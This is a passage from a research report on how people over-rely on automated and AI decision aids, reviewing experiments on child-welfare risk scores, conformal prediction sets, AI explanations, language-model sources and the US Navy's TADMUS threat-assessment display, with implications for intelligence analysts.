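The rules may explain some of this asymmetry, since closing a mandatory case required approval and investigating a low-scoring one did not. The workers may also have worried more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of judges in Maryland that found resistance in the other direction. When clerical errors produced the wrong sentencing recommendation, judges tended to accept sentences that were too short for violent offences and discount those that were too long.

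A displayed score is "wrong" here if it differed from the one the program would have calculated with the right inputs. Even a correctly calculated score can misstate a child's risk. The investigation results provide a partial check on the workers' choices. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated risk and for 15% of the others. So the extra cases that the workers picked out often needed attention. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases they closed without one.

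### What made the difference?

The call workers had evidence that the fault didn't affect. They had heard the caller, and they could look up the family's history in the records system, which still held the correct information. Their errors were therefore partly independent of the program's, which is when a person adds most to a machine. The passport officers had only the photographs the software had already compared. An analyst who reads only the reports a search program selected is closer to the passport officers' position.

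The workers had also done the job without a score, so they knew how to reach a decision from the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined after the program was introduced will do as well. Time probably mattered too, since the workers could examine a family's records before deciding, while the passport officers had 18 seconds.

Each report had a single score, with no alternatives listed. A worker who disagreed with a score of 14 could treat the case as more serious. An analyst who disagrees with "attack" at the top of a list has to put another explanation in its place, and may also feel a need to defend that choice. The scores also came without explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing workers the program's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records themselves.

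The type of question may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on over-reliance concerns diagnosis, such as finding the cause of a cockpit alarm, where a person could in principle discover the truth. Research on people's reluctance to use algorithms mostly concerns forecasts of behaviour, where everyone makes mistakes. If that pattern holds in intelligence work, an analyst might accept a program's identification of a tank too readily and reject its forecast of an attack too often.

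The Allegheny study can't show which of these differences was decisive, because it used past records and all the conditions were present at once. It is still strong evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable, because the trained staff were making real decisions and didn't know anyone would test them on the fault.

### Who is most affected?

Expertise in the task helps, but years in the job may not. Among the passport staff, White and colleagues found no relation between length of service and accuracy, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The seven specialist examiners were 21 percentage points more accurate than the other officers. They missed matches about as often as the others but chose the wrong face much less often, which is the skill a person needs when software supplies convincing wrong answers. The study can't show whether they acquired this skill through training and feedback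 or became examiners because they already had it.

Experts can still depend on automation, and being good at a task does not make them hard to mislead. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) tested air traffic controllers with a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. With a reliable tool, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than without one. With an imperfect tool, their performance dropped significantly, even though they felt more confident about working without it. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2019 experiment in which misleading background information influenced experienced crime-scene investigators as much as it influenced students.

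How much people rely on an AI's advice also depends on how much they know about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's stated competence also affected reliance.

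This compares different people, so it doesn't prove that a short course on AI would make an analyst more gullible. But it gives an agency a reason to test people after such a course instead of assuming the course made them more careful. The participants were also members of the public, and a trained analyst would know much more about aircraft.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found heavier reliance in two experiments on telling enemies from civilians. Participants briefly saw a series of images, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian. They then classified one image from memory and decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could reconsider. The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their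 accuracy fell substantially.

Random advice shows how costly this habit can be. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and reverses two-thirds of their answers whenever such a robot disagrees. In those cases, they end up right only 43% of the time:

$$0.70 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.30 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.43$$

Participants would have done better to ignore the robot, but they had no good way to find this out because the images disappeared too quickly for them to go back and check. An analyst can usually reopen a report, and the Allegheny workers show how useful that can be. Holbrook's experiments are a better guide to the last minutes before a strike, when nobody has time to look again.

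### Would a set of answers work better?

A program could show a set of answers, such as "attack or exercise", instead of a single winner. The set would include the right answer in a known share of cases, called its coverage. Conformal prediction produces such sets from the scores of almost any classifier. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*.

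The developers take past cases with known answers. For each one, they subtract the probability that the program gave to the right answer from 1, so a large result means the program did badly. They sort the $n$ results from smallest to largest and choose a cutoff. If they want the sets to miss the right answer in at most a share $\alpha$ of cases, the cutoff is the result in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

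where the brackets mean "round up". For a new case, the program does the same subtraction for every possible answer and includes those that fall below the cutoff.

With 19 past cases and a target of 90%, $k$ is 18. Suppose the eighteenth result is 0.80. The program then includes every answer to which it gives a probability of more than 20%:

| Attack | Exercise | Rotation | Set on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
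| 97% | 2% | 1% | Attack |
| 75% | 22% | 3% | Attack, exercise |
| 36% | 34% | 30% | Attack, exercise, rotation |

All three rows have the same ranking, but the size of the set shows how unsure the program is. The guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated. But it requires new cases to resemble the old ones, so it can fail if an enemy changes tactics.

Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets with 450 people. The tasks were to name objects photographed from odd angles, identify the emotion in online comments, and decide what kind of thing a name referred to. Participants received no help, the program's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The researchers chose the target for the conformal sets so that both kinds of list would include the right answer about equally often, and they hid the program's ranking and scores from participants.

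In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the fixed lists of three, though not always faster than people without help. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the information a set's size gives about uncertainty. But the sets were also shorter than the fixed lists, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so participants had fewer wrong answers to reject. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

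The experiment also doesn't show that a set works better than a single top answer, because no group received only the top answer. Cresswell and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that made this comparison, but its researchers had picked the images by hand to highlight cases such as those where the top answer was wrong. A set could work better or worse than a top answer. In the emotion task, the program's top answer was right 67% of the time, and the conformal set included the right answer 92% of the time. A person who can tell the answers in the set apart could do much better than the top answer, but someone who has to guess between two answers will be right half of the time at best, and would do better to take the top answer.

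*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. An analyst with calibrated probabilities can weigh the chance of an attack against the drawbacks of a precaution. The set "attack, exercise" doesn't show whether the chance of an attack is 75% or 25%, and the right precautions may be very different in each case. The analyst might treat both outcomes as equally likely, prepare for the worse one, or go back to the reports, and the coverage guarantee gives no reason to prefer any of these.

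The guarantee is weak for rare events because it applies to the average over all cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 district-weeks with 20 attacks, a program that always displayed the set "no attack" would have a coverage of 98% and miss every attack. Developers can avoid this by setting a separate cutoff from past attacks alone. To guarantee that the set will include "attack" before 90% of attacks, they need at least nine past attacks, and for 99% they need at least 99. With only nine, the cutoff is the lowest probability that the program gave to any of them. If that was 1%, the set must include "attack" whenever the probability is at least 1%, which could be nearly every week.

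## Do explanations help people tell right assessments from wrong ones?

An explanation could expose a program's mistakes. An analyst who learns that "attack, 75%" depends mainly on one report about blood supplies can check that report, and will reconsider the assessment if the report is false. But even a bad explanation could persuade people, since an assessment with reasons sounds better founded than a score alone.

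If explanations expose mistakes, people who see them should follow wrong outputs less often, whereas if explanations merely persuade, people should follow all outputs more often, right or wrong. Overall accuracy can't show which is happening, because it can rise in both cases. Suppose an explanation makes analysts ten percentage points more likely to follow any answer to a yes-or-no question, and the program is right 90% of the time. The analysts gain 9 points of accuracy from its right answers and lose 1 point from its wrong ones, so they become 8 points more accurate without getting any better at spotting errors.

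### Experiments on military tasks

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had told them why it might err. That explanation increased both trust and reliance, including when they were unwarranted.

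This result supports the view that explanations persuade people, but the explanation was unusual because it described the aid's general weaknesses and gave no reasons for individual answers. People who know that shadows can cause the aid to make mistakes may forgive those mistakes more easily, but they still can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular slide.

The US Army later tested explanations of particular recommendations. Its researchers based their displays on a model that adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to what a software agent should show about itself. The most basic display shows the agent's plan. A fuller one adds its reasoning, and the fullest adds its predictions and its uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared such displays. Participants played the operator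 of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles and gave the vehicles orders with an agent's help. In 2020, Stowers and colleagues reported another experiment from the same programme.

According to a summary in Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, fuller displays made people better at accepting the agent's plan when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which covers this system and another for infantry working with a ground robot, also reports better performance and better-calibrated trust. If the displays had only made the plans more persuasive, people would not have rejected more of the wrong ones. The fuller displays probably helped because they gave operators something to compare with their orders. If a boat's predicted arrival time is 14:20 and the mission requires it by 14:00, the operator can reject the plan without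 knowing how the agent chose it.

For some years there was little evidence. DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, counted five studies that had varied an agent's transparency, including Mercado's. By 2022 van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir could review 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found a general trend towards better awareness and performance, without extra mental workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. But results varied with the task, the type of agent and the design of the display. In one experiment on military agents, access to the agent's reasoning made people less complacent, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again.

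Another approach is to show the circumstances that make a recommendation more or less reliable, such as the age of the weather report it relies on. Rovira and colleagues tested this approach in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*. Their 17 participants redirected surveillance aircraft and other sensors at short notice, using a program that suggested new routes and was right 80% of the time. When the program was right, participants covered more of what they needed to observe than they did by hand. When it was wrong, their performance suffered, but less so if the display also showed the state of the factors that affected the suggestion's reliability.

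Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, found something similar in a larger online experiment. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, and a computer then agreed or disagreed with them. Only some had first seen background information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. In one phase, with 90 participants, the computer was right only 60% of the time and failed under a specific condition that nobody had told them about. Those who had seen the background information made better decisions before and after hearing from the computer, and were better at working out when it failed. Part of the gain therefore came from understanding the situation better, which would have helped them even without a computer.

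### Reviews, exam questions and patients

Larger experiments outside the military had less favourable results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on three tasks, with about 100 online workers in each condition. In two of the tasks, workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The third used the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the workers, so that people couldn't do well just by deferring to it. On the review tasks, they also paid workers a bonus for beating the AI's accuracy.

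For the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI didn't raise accuracy further. It was 88%, and the difference could easily be chance. The other two tasks had the same pattern. For the reviews, highlights chosen by a person worked no better than automatic ones, so the quality of the automatic highlights doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

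Explanations can have almost no effect on average accuracy because they help in some cases and hurt in others. When Bansal and colleagues separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, they found that explaining the top answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right. In the beer and law school tasks, it lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong. This is what we would expect if explanations persuade people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is right. In one example, the AI labeled a review positive that opened with praise but ended negatively, and someone who read only the highlighted opening would have agreed.

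The researchers also tried showing the evidence for the AI's two leading answers, much like giving an analyst the cases for both "exercise" and "attack". In the pilot experiment, people over-relied on the AI less than when only its top answer was explained, but they also gained less when it was right. A third version showed the evidence for both answers only when the AI was unsure. As the researchers had hoped, people then agreed less with the answers the AI was unsure about, but overall accuracy still didn't improve, probably because this version didn't help with errors the AI made confidently.

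Explanations can also fail to help professionals. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians used symptoms, examination results, laboratory tests and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a model the researchers deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

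| What clinicians saw | Accuracy with the standard model | Accuracy with the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations recovered only about 2.3 of those points. That recovery wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they don't rule out a modest benefit. They also don't show that explanations made wrong predictions more persuasive.

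The recovery was small even though the explanations often revealed the model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have ignored the model and expected to be right about 73% of the time, but clinicians shown the explanations were still nine points below that.

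A smaller study had a similar result. It was one of only eight studies, about 16% of the sample, that the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated as having a low risk of bias. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the regions that influenced the prediction highlighted as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the highlights raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

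### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

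People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Explanations made almost no difference to either result:

| Comparison | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.65 | +0.62 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.21 | −0.25 |

The differences between the columns are far smaller than the uncertainty in each figure. This is good evidence against the idea that adding any explanation to any program will help. It is weaker evidence that explanations do nothing, because the averages combine right and wrong advice, and Bansal's experiment shows how the effects can cancel. The averages also combine very different kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words and written arguments. The comparison is also mostly between separate experiments, which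 differ in their tasks and participants.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find the studies and extract their results, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern had hardly changed. People with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

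The newer finding doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. If an AI is usually better than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will raise their accuracy. A better test is whether explanations help people working with an AI outperform both the AI alone and people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues report no link between explanations and this kind of gain, but only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that allowed the comparison. They also call the analysis exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

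### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Fok and Weld offer the best account of these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. Their main example is a program whose output is that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the program draws the path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science are similar, in that a solution may take a very long time to find but is quick to check.

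Highlighted words can confirm the answer to some questions but are useless for others. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the program highlights "born in Ulm" in a reliable encyclopedia, the person can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If the question is whether a film review is favourable, a highlighted sentence of praise is not enough, because the rest of the review may be hostile. The person has to read the whole review, just as they would without the highlight.

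The cost of checking matters as much as whether checking is possible. Suppose it takes an analyst 60 minutes to make an assessment from the reports, and the program is right 80% of the time. With a good explanation, the analyst can check each output reliably in 10 minutes and redo only the wrong ones. The average time per assessment is

$$10 + 0.2 \times 60 = 22 \text{ minutes}.$$

If the check takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62 minutes, and the analyst would save time by ignoring the program. In general, checking saves time only if it takes less than $aT$, where $a$ is the share of cases the program gets right and $T$ is the time the full task takes. Here $aT$ is 48 minutes.

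The analyst can also accept every output without checking, which takes almost no time. Using the 10-minute check instead adds an average of 22 minutes per assessment and corrects an error in one assessment out of five, so each corrected error takes 110 minutes. Redoing every assessment takes 300 minutes per corrected error. An analyst with a long queue of reports may consider 110 minutes worthwhile but not 300. A quicker check can therefore reduce over-reliance even if the analyst's attitude to the program stays the same.

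*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning in five experiments with 731 online participants. People had to find the right exit from a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit, which was wrong in a fifth of the test mazes. In the first experiment, some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. The mazes had 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side.

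Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in either, but in the hardest mazes it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. This fits the account, because tracing the highlighted path saves a great deal of effort in a hard maze but little in one that is easy to solve anyway.

The next experiment varied the effort needed to read the explanation. Some participants saw the path as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right", beside the maze. The list held the same information as the highlighted path but was tedious to follow. It led to more over-reliance than the highlighted path in both medium and hard mazes, and was no better than no explanation. In a further experiment, the display made errors easier to see by ending the path where it crossed a wall or changing the path's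 colour from that point on. This reduced over-reliance further. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for a correct answer, so the reward mattered as well as the effort.

The coloured path shows what an ideal explanation could achieve, but few real programs could provide one like it, because a program that could detect where its path crossed a wall wouldn't have suggested that path. The nearest equivalent in intelligence work would be a display that uses a record of dependencies, like the one in Gadbois's naval program, to mark every conclusion that depends on a withdrawn report.

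### How well the account fits

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and classify each explanation by whether it allowed people to verify the answer:

| Could people use the explanation to verify the answer? | Results | Person and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions in the top row, people did as well with the AI's answer and confidence alone, so the explanation may have added nothing. Two of the three are from Bansal's experiment. The pattern is clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published. Whether a written argument "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement, and they could easily have been more willing to say it did when the explanation had worked. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers fixed their main predictions in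 advance, although the highlighted path didn't help in medium mazes as they had expected. The account predicts the direction of the effect but not how much less effort a check has to take before people bother with it.

It explains the military results fairly well. Dzindolet's students learned why the aid might err but were given nothing they could check on the slide, and they relied on the aid more whether or not that was warranted. The Army's planning agents showed expected consequences that an operator could compare with the mission. Rovira's display gave people an easy way to recognise the conditions in which suggestions were doubtful, though it didn't let them verify a route directly.

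The hospital experiment only partly fits Fok and Weld's account. As the account predicts, marks on an X-ray do little to help a clinician verify a diagnosis of pneumonia, because they can't confirm that the patient has it. But the marks could show that the model's prediction was based on something irrelevant, which gave a clinician who noticed good reason to disregard it. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be uncommon. Programs often make bad decisions for plausible reasons. They also sometimes reach the right answer for a bad reason, so a strange explanation doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. A clinician who spots the fault must still make the diagnosis from scratch. None of this explains why the clinicians did so much worse than they had done alone. They may not have understood the marks, or the prediction may already have shaped how they saw the case.

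On this account, an explanation can help with a single decision even if it isn't faithful. If a program concludes that there are tanks at the crossroads through an obscure calculation, but then cites a clear photograph of them, the analyst can check the claim against the photograph. A complete and faithful list of several hundred likelihoods may be too long to check. Faithfulness matters more when the analyst wants to know how the program will behave next time, or when engineers have to repair it.

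Ranked assessments are hard to verify because they compare several possibilities. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, where a program names the nearest exit and draws the path to it. Tracing that path shows that the exit can be reached, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, though they didn't test this. Similarly, a list of reports that fit "attack" doesn't show that an attack is more likely than an exercise. An analyst would need to see how well each report fits both, as with the likelihoods in the earlier border example.

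Even then, the analyst can check only some of the claims. The analyst may call the patrol and learn that it never saw any fuel trucks. The analyst can then correct the assessment, but still can't conclude that no attack is coming. And if every report is true, the forecast may still be wrong, because the enemy commander may not have decided yet whether to attack. Explanations can therefore help analysts check the evidence behind a warning more than the warning itself.

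### Language-model answers, sources and contradictions

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, and users can often look up the facts in those reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable and looked for sources to check the details.

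The researchers then tested both features in an experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from an imaginary model, Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, and half of them were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The first two columns of figures in the table show the share of final answers that were correct. The last column applies the same rates to a hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time.

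| Shown with the answer | Model right | Model wrong | Overall, if the model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

The explanation raised people's accuracy by 11 points when the model was right and lowered it by nearly 5 when the model was wrong, as expected if explanations persuade people to accept the model's answer. Sources raised accuracy in both cases, with the largest gain, 10 points, when the model was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that gain.

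The best display depends on how often the model is right and how much each kind of error matters. With a model that is right 90% of the time, showing the explanation and sources together would give the highest overall accuracy, but all four figures in the last column are below the 90% that people would reach by accepting every answer. These figures assume that people would behave the same way with a better model, which is unlikely if they learn how good it is. If following a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, showing sources alone may be better.

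Accuracy on wrong answers was low because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and because the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. The figures are useful for comparing the displays, but they are weak evidence of how often people follow wrong answers in everyday use.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without sources, 65% of participants said they were likely to ask one if the answer came alone, compared with 28% if it came with an explanation. Participants also felt more confident in their final answer when they saw an explanation. For an analyst, failing to ask the next question could be as damaging as the error itself, because that question might have been about a report that the program missed.

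Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question. Even then, people faced with a wrong answer ended up right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they opened no sources. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. In ordinary use, a model may cite a document that doesn't support its claim, or one that doesn't exist. Several participants said that links alone made an answer more credible. If people seldom open the links, bad sources could make answers more persuasive without making errors easier to find.

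Contradictions in an explanation gave people a way to find errors without looking anything up. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, people gave the right answer 30% of the time, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent.

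Even so, about 70% of people accepted the contradictory answers. Their accuracy was only slightly higher than the 27% people reached on wrong answers without an explanation, so the contradictions did little more than undo the harm that a fluent explanation causes. The contradictions also arose by chance in three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Kim and colleagues note that people may miss contradictions in long or technical answers. The answers also date from 2024, and newer models' mistakes may contain fewer such plain contradictions.

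Explanations were also of uneven benefit in the 2026 experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, described earlier, where they helped only when the advice was right. The most promising design for an intelligence tool links each claim to the exact report passage it is based on, which is much quicker to check than a general reference to a long document. It is unclear whether analysts would open the passages on a busy night. A program could also compare the model's statements with one another and point out conflicts.

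### From volunteers to analysts

None of these experiments asked trained intelligence analysts to judge an enemy's intentions from a ranked list. Most used students or online workers, who had little at stake and knew only what the researchers had taught them about the subject. There are reasons to expect analysts to do better with explanations than these participants did, but also reasons to expect similar results.

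Analysts can use their knowledge to check some explanations that would otherwise only seem plausible. An analyst who reads that blood supplies indicate an attack may know that this army also moves blood on exercises, whereas a volunteer has no way to judge the claim.

People who are good at a task may also be better at deciding when to follow the program. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was better alone, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. They illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

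| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who know birds well seem able to tell when the AI has misidentified one, while people who can barely spot a fake review seem unable to tell when the AI has misjudged one. If this is right, explanations should be most useful to analysts in the parts of their work where they already outperform the program.

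Being a professional doesn't by itself guarantee an advantage. In the same analysis, experts and non-experts working with AI both fell short of the better of human or AI alone by 0.23. The clinicians in the hospital experiment had relevant training and still followed a biased model. The 2026 update found that online workers gained less from generative AI than other participants, so experiments on such workers may understate how much AI helps professionals. But that comparison measured the effect of AI in general, not of explanations.

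Analysts have more reason to be right than someone doing mazes for a few dollars, and in the maze experiments higher rewards reduced over-reliance. But analysts also have less time for each question, which should have the opposite effect. A volunteer who spends two minutes on a single source has no other work waiting, while an analyst may have hundreds of reports to get through.

The largest difference between the experiments and analysts' work is probably that the experimental questions had answers people could check, such as whether a maze has a path or where Einstein was born. Much of an analyst's work is similar, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a tank or whether two reports come from the same source. The experiments are a reasonable guide to that work, and they support explanations that direct analysts to the evidence. But no explanation can make a prediction of what an enemy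 will do next quick to verify, and the evidence from volunteers and clinicians gives little basis for expecting that reasons alone will help analysts recognise a wrong prediction.

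## What else makes the human check work better?

Besides adding explanations, designers can change how the screen arranges the evidence, when the analyst sees the program's answer, and how many cases arrive each hour. Most of these measures take extra time, and some lead people to reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

### The Navy's lists of evidence for and against

The US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The programme built a decision support system for the two officers who decide whether to fire, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer.

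*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains why it is hard to tell whether an aircraft is a threat. About twelve kinds of information are relevant, and two or three of them are rarely enough to decide. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be, but many fly in between. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be taking aim or may be slowing for another reason.

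People's limited memory adds to the difficulty. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes early tests in which experienced officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a track throughout the exercise, whatever they learned later.

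One part of the new display, called "basis for assessment", was meant to counter this last habit. According to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, it lists the evidence for a hypothesis, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer must make to accept it. Suppose an aircraft at 12,000 feet is heading for the ship, slowing down and not answering the radio. The lists might look like this:

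| | Threat | Not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Heading for the ship, slowing down, no answer | No military radar signal |
| Evidence against | No military radar signal | Heading for the ship, slowing down, no answer |
| Assumptions | It carries a weapon, and the pilot has switched the radar off | Its radio can't receive the warnings, and it is slowing down to land |

The assumptions are especially useful because they suggest what to check. For example, an officer could send a friendly aircraft to see whether this one carries a weapon. The lists also put the contrary evidence beside the program's assessment, so the officer doesn't have to look for it. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison cite a study of Army intelligence analysts that gives this idea some support. In that study, displays that made uncertainty about enemy positions explicit reduced the tendency to favour evidence for an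 existing view. However, the designers fixed the possible conclusions in advance, and a pilot who only wants to harass the ship doesn't fit neatly under either of them.

Eight teams of experienced officers tried the system in a simulator. Each team played two peacekeeping scenarios with both the system and the usual displays, and two with the usual displays alone. The scenarios presented many ambiguous aircraft in a short time. At set moments, the researchers asked which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

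With the system, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then. Teams were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data. They didn't issue more warnings. Extra warnings could have provoked aircraft that weren't hostile.

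These results are encouraging, but they show little about whether the lists of evidence helped. Morrison and colleagues didn't test the parts of the display separately, so the gains may have come from simpler aids, such as a graph of each aircraft's past altitude and range. The officers mostly used the upper half of the screen, which held these quick summaries, while the lists were in the lower half. Officers said the lists helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read them. They also rated the lists highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the experiment didn't count such mistakes.

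Morrison and colleagues also report no results for cases in which the system's own threat assessment was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the display reduced or increased over-reliance. Officers who simply adopted the system's priority order could also have found the critical tracks sooner.

In *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress decision support system*, Schmorrow (1998) tested the second version of the system against three targets. It met the target for satisfaction among the officers who used it, but missed those for ease of use and for completing 90% of tasks.

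Another follow-up found that the display's list of possible responses could influence officers' orders. In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making*, St. John (1998) showed 16 naval officers printed screens, each describing one aircraft and listing possible responses. The officers had 15 seconds per screen and could order anything, whether or not it was on the list. For aircraft that were probably civilian, one version of the list contained only the five mildest responses. Officers gave milder orders when they saw this version than when they saw the full list, and highly experienced officers were influenced as much as the others.

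The officers' ratings of how threatening each aircraft was did not change with the list they saw, so a commander who checks only the officer's assessment could miss the display's influence on what the officer does. When a third version kept the full list and coloured the responses that suited the aircraft, officers gave orders similar to those they gave with the plain full list. Keeping every option in view is a simple way to limit the list's influence on orders, but it also reduces the benefit when the shorter list is right. For aircraft that were probably hostile, the lists made no significant difference in this experiment, although they had in an earlier one.

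### Judging first, and other ways to make people think

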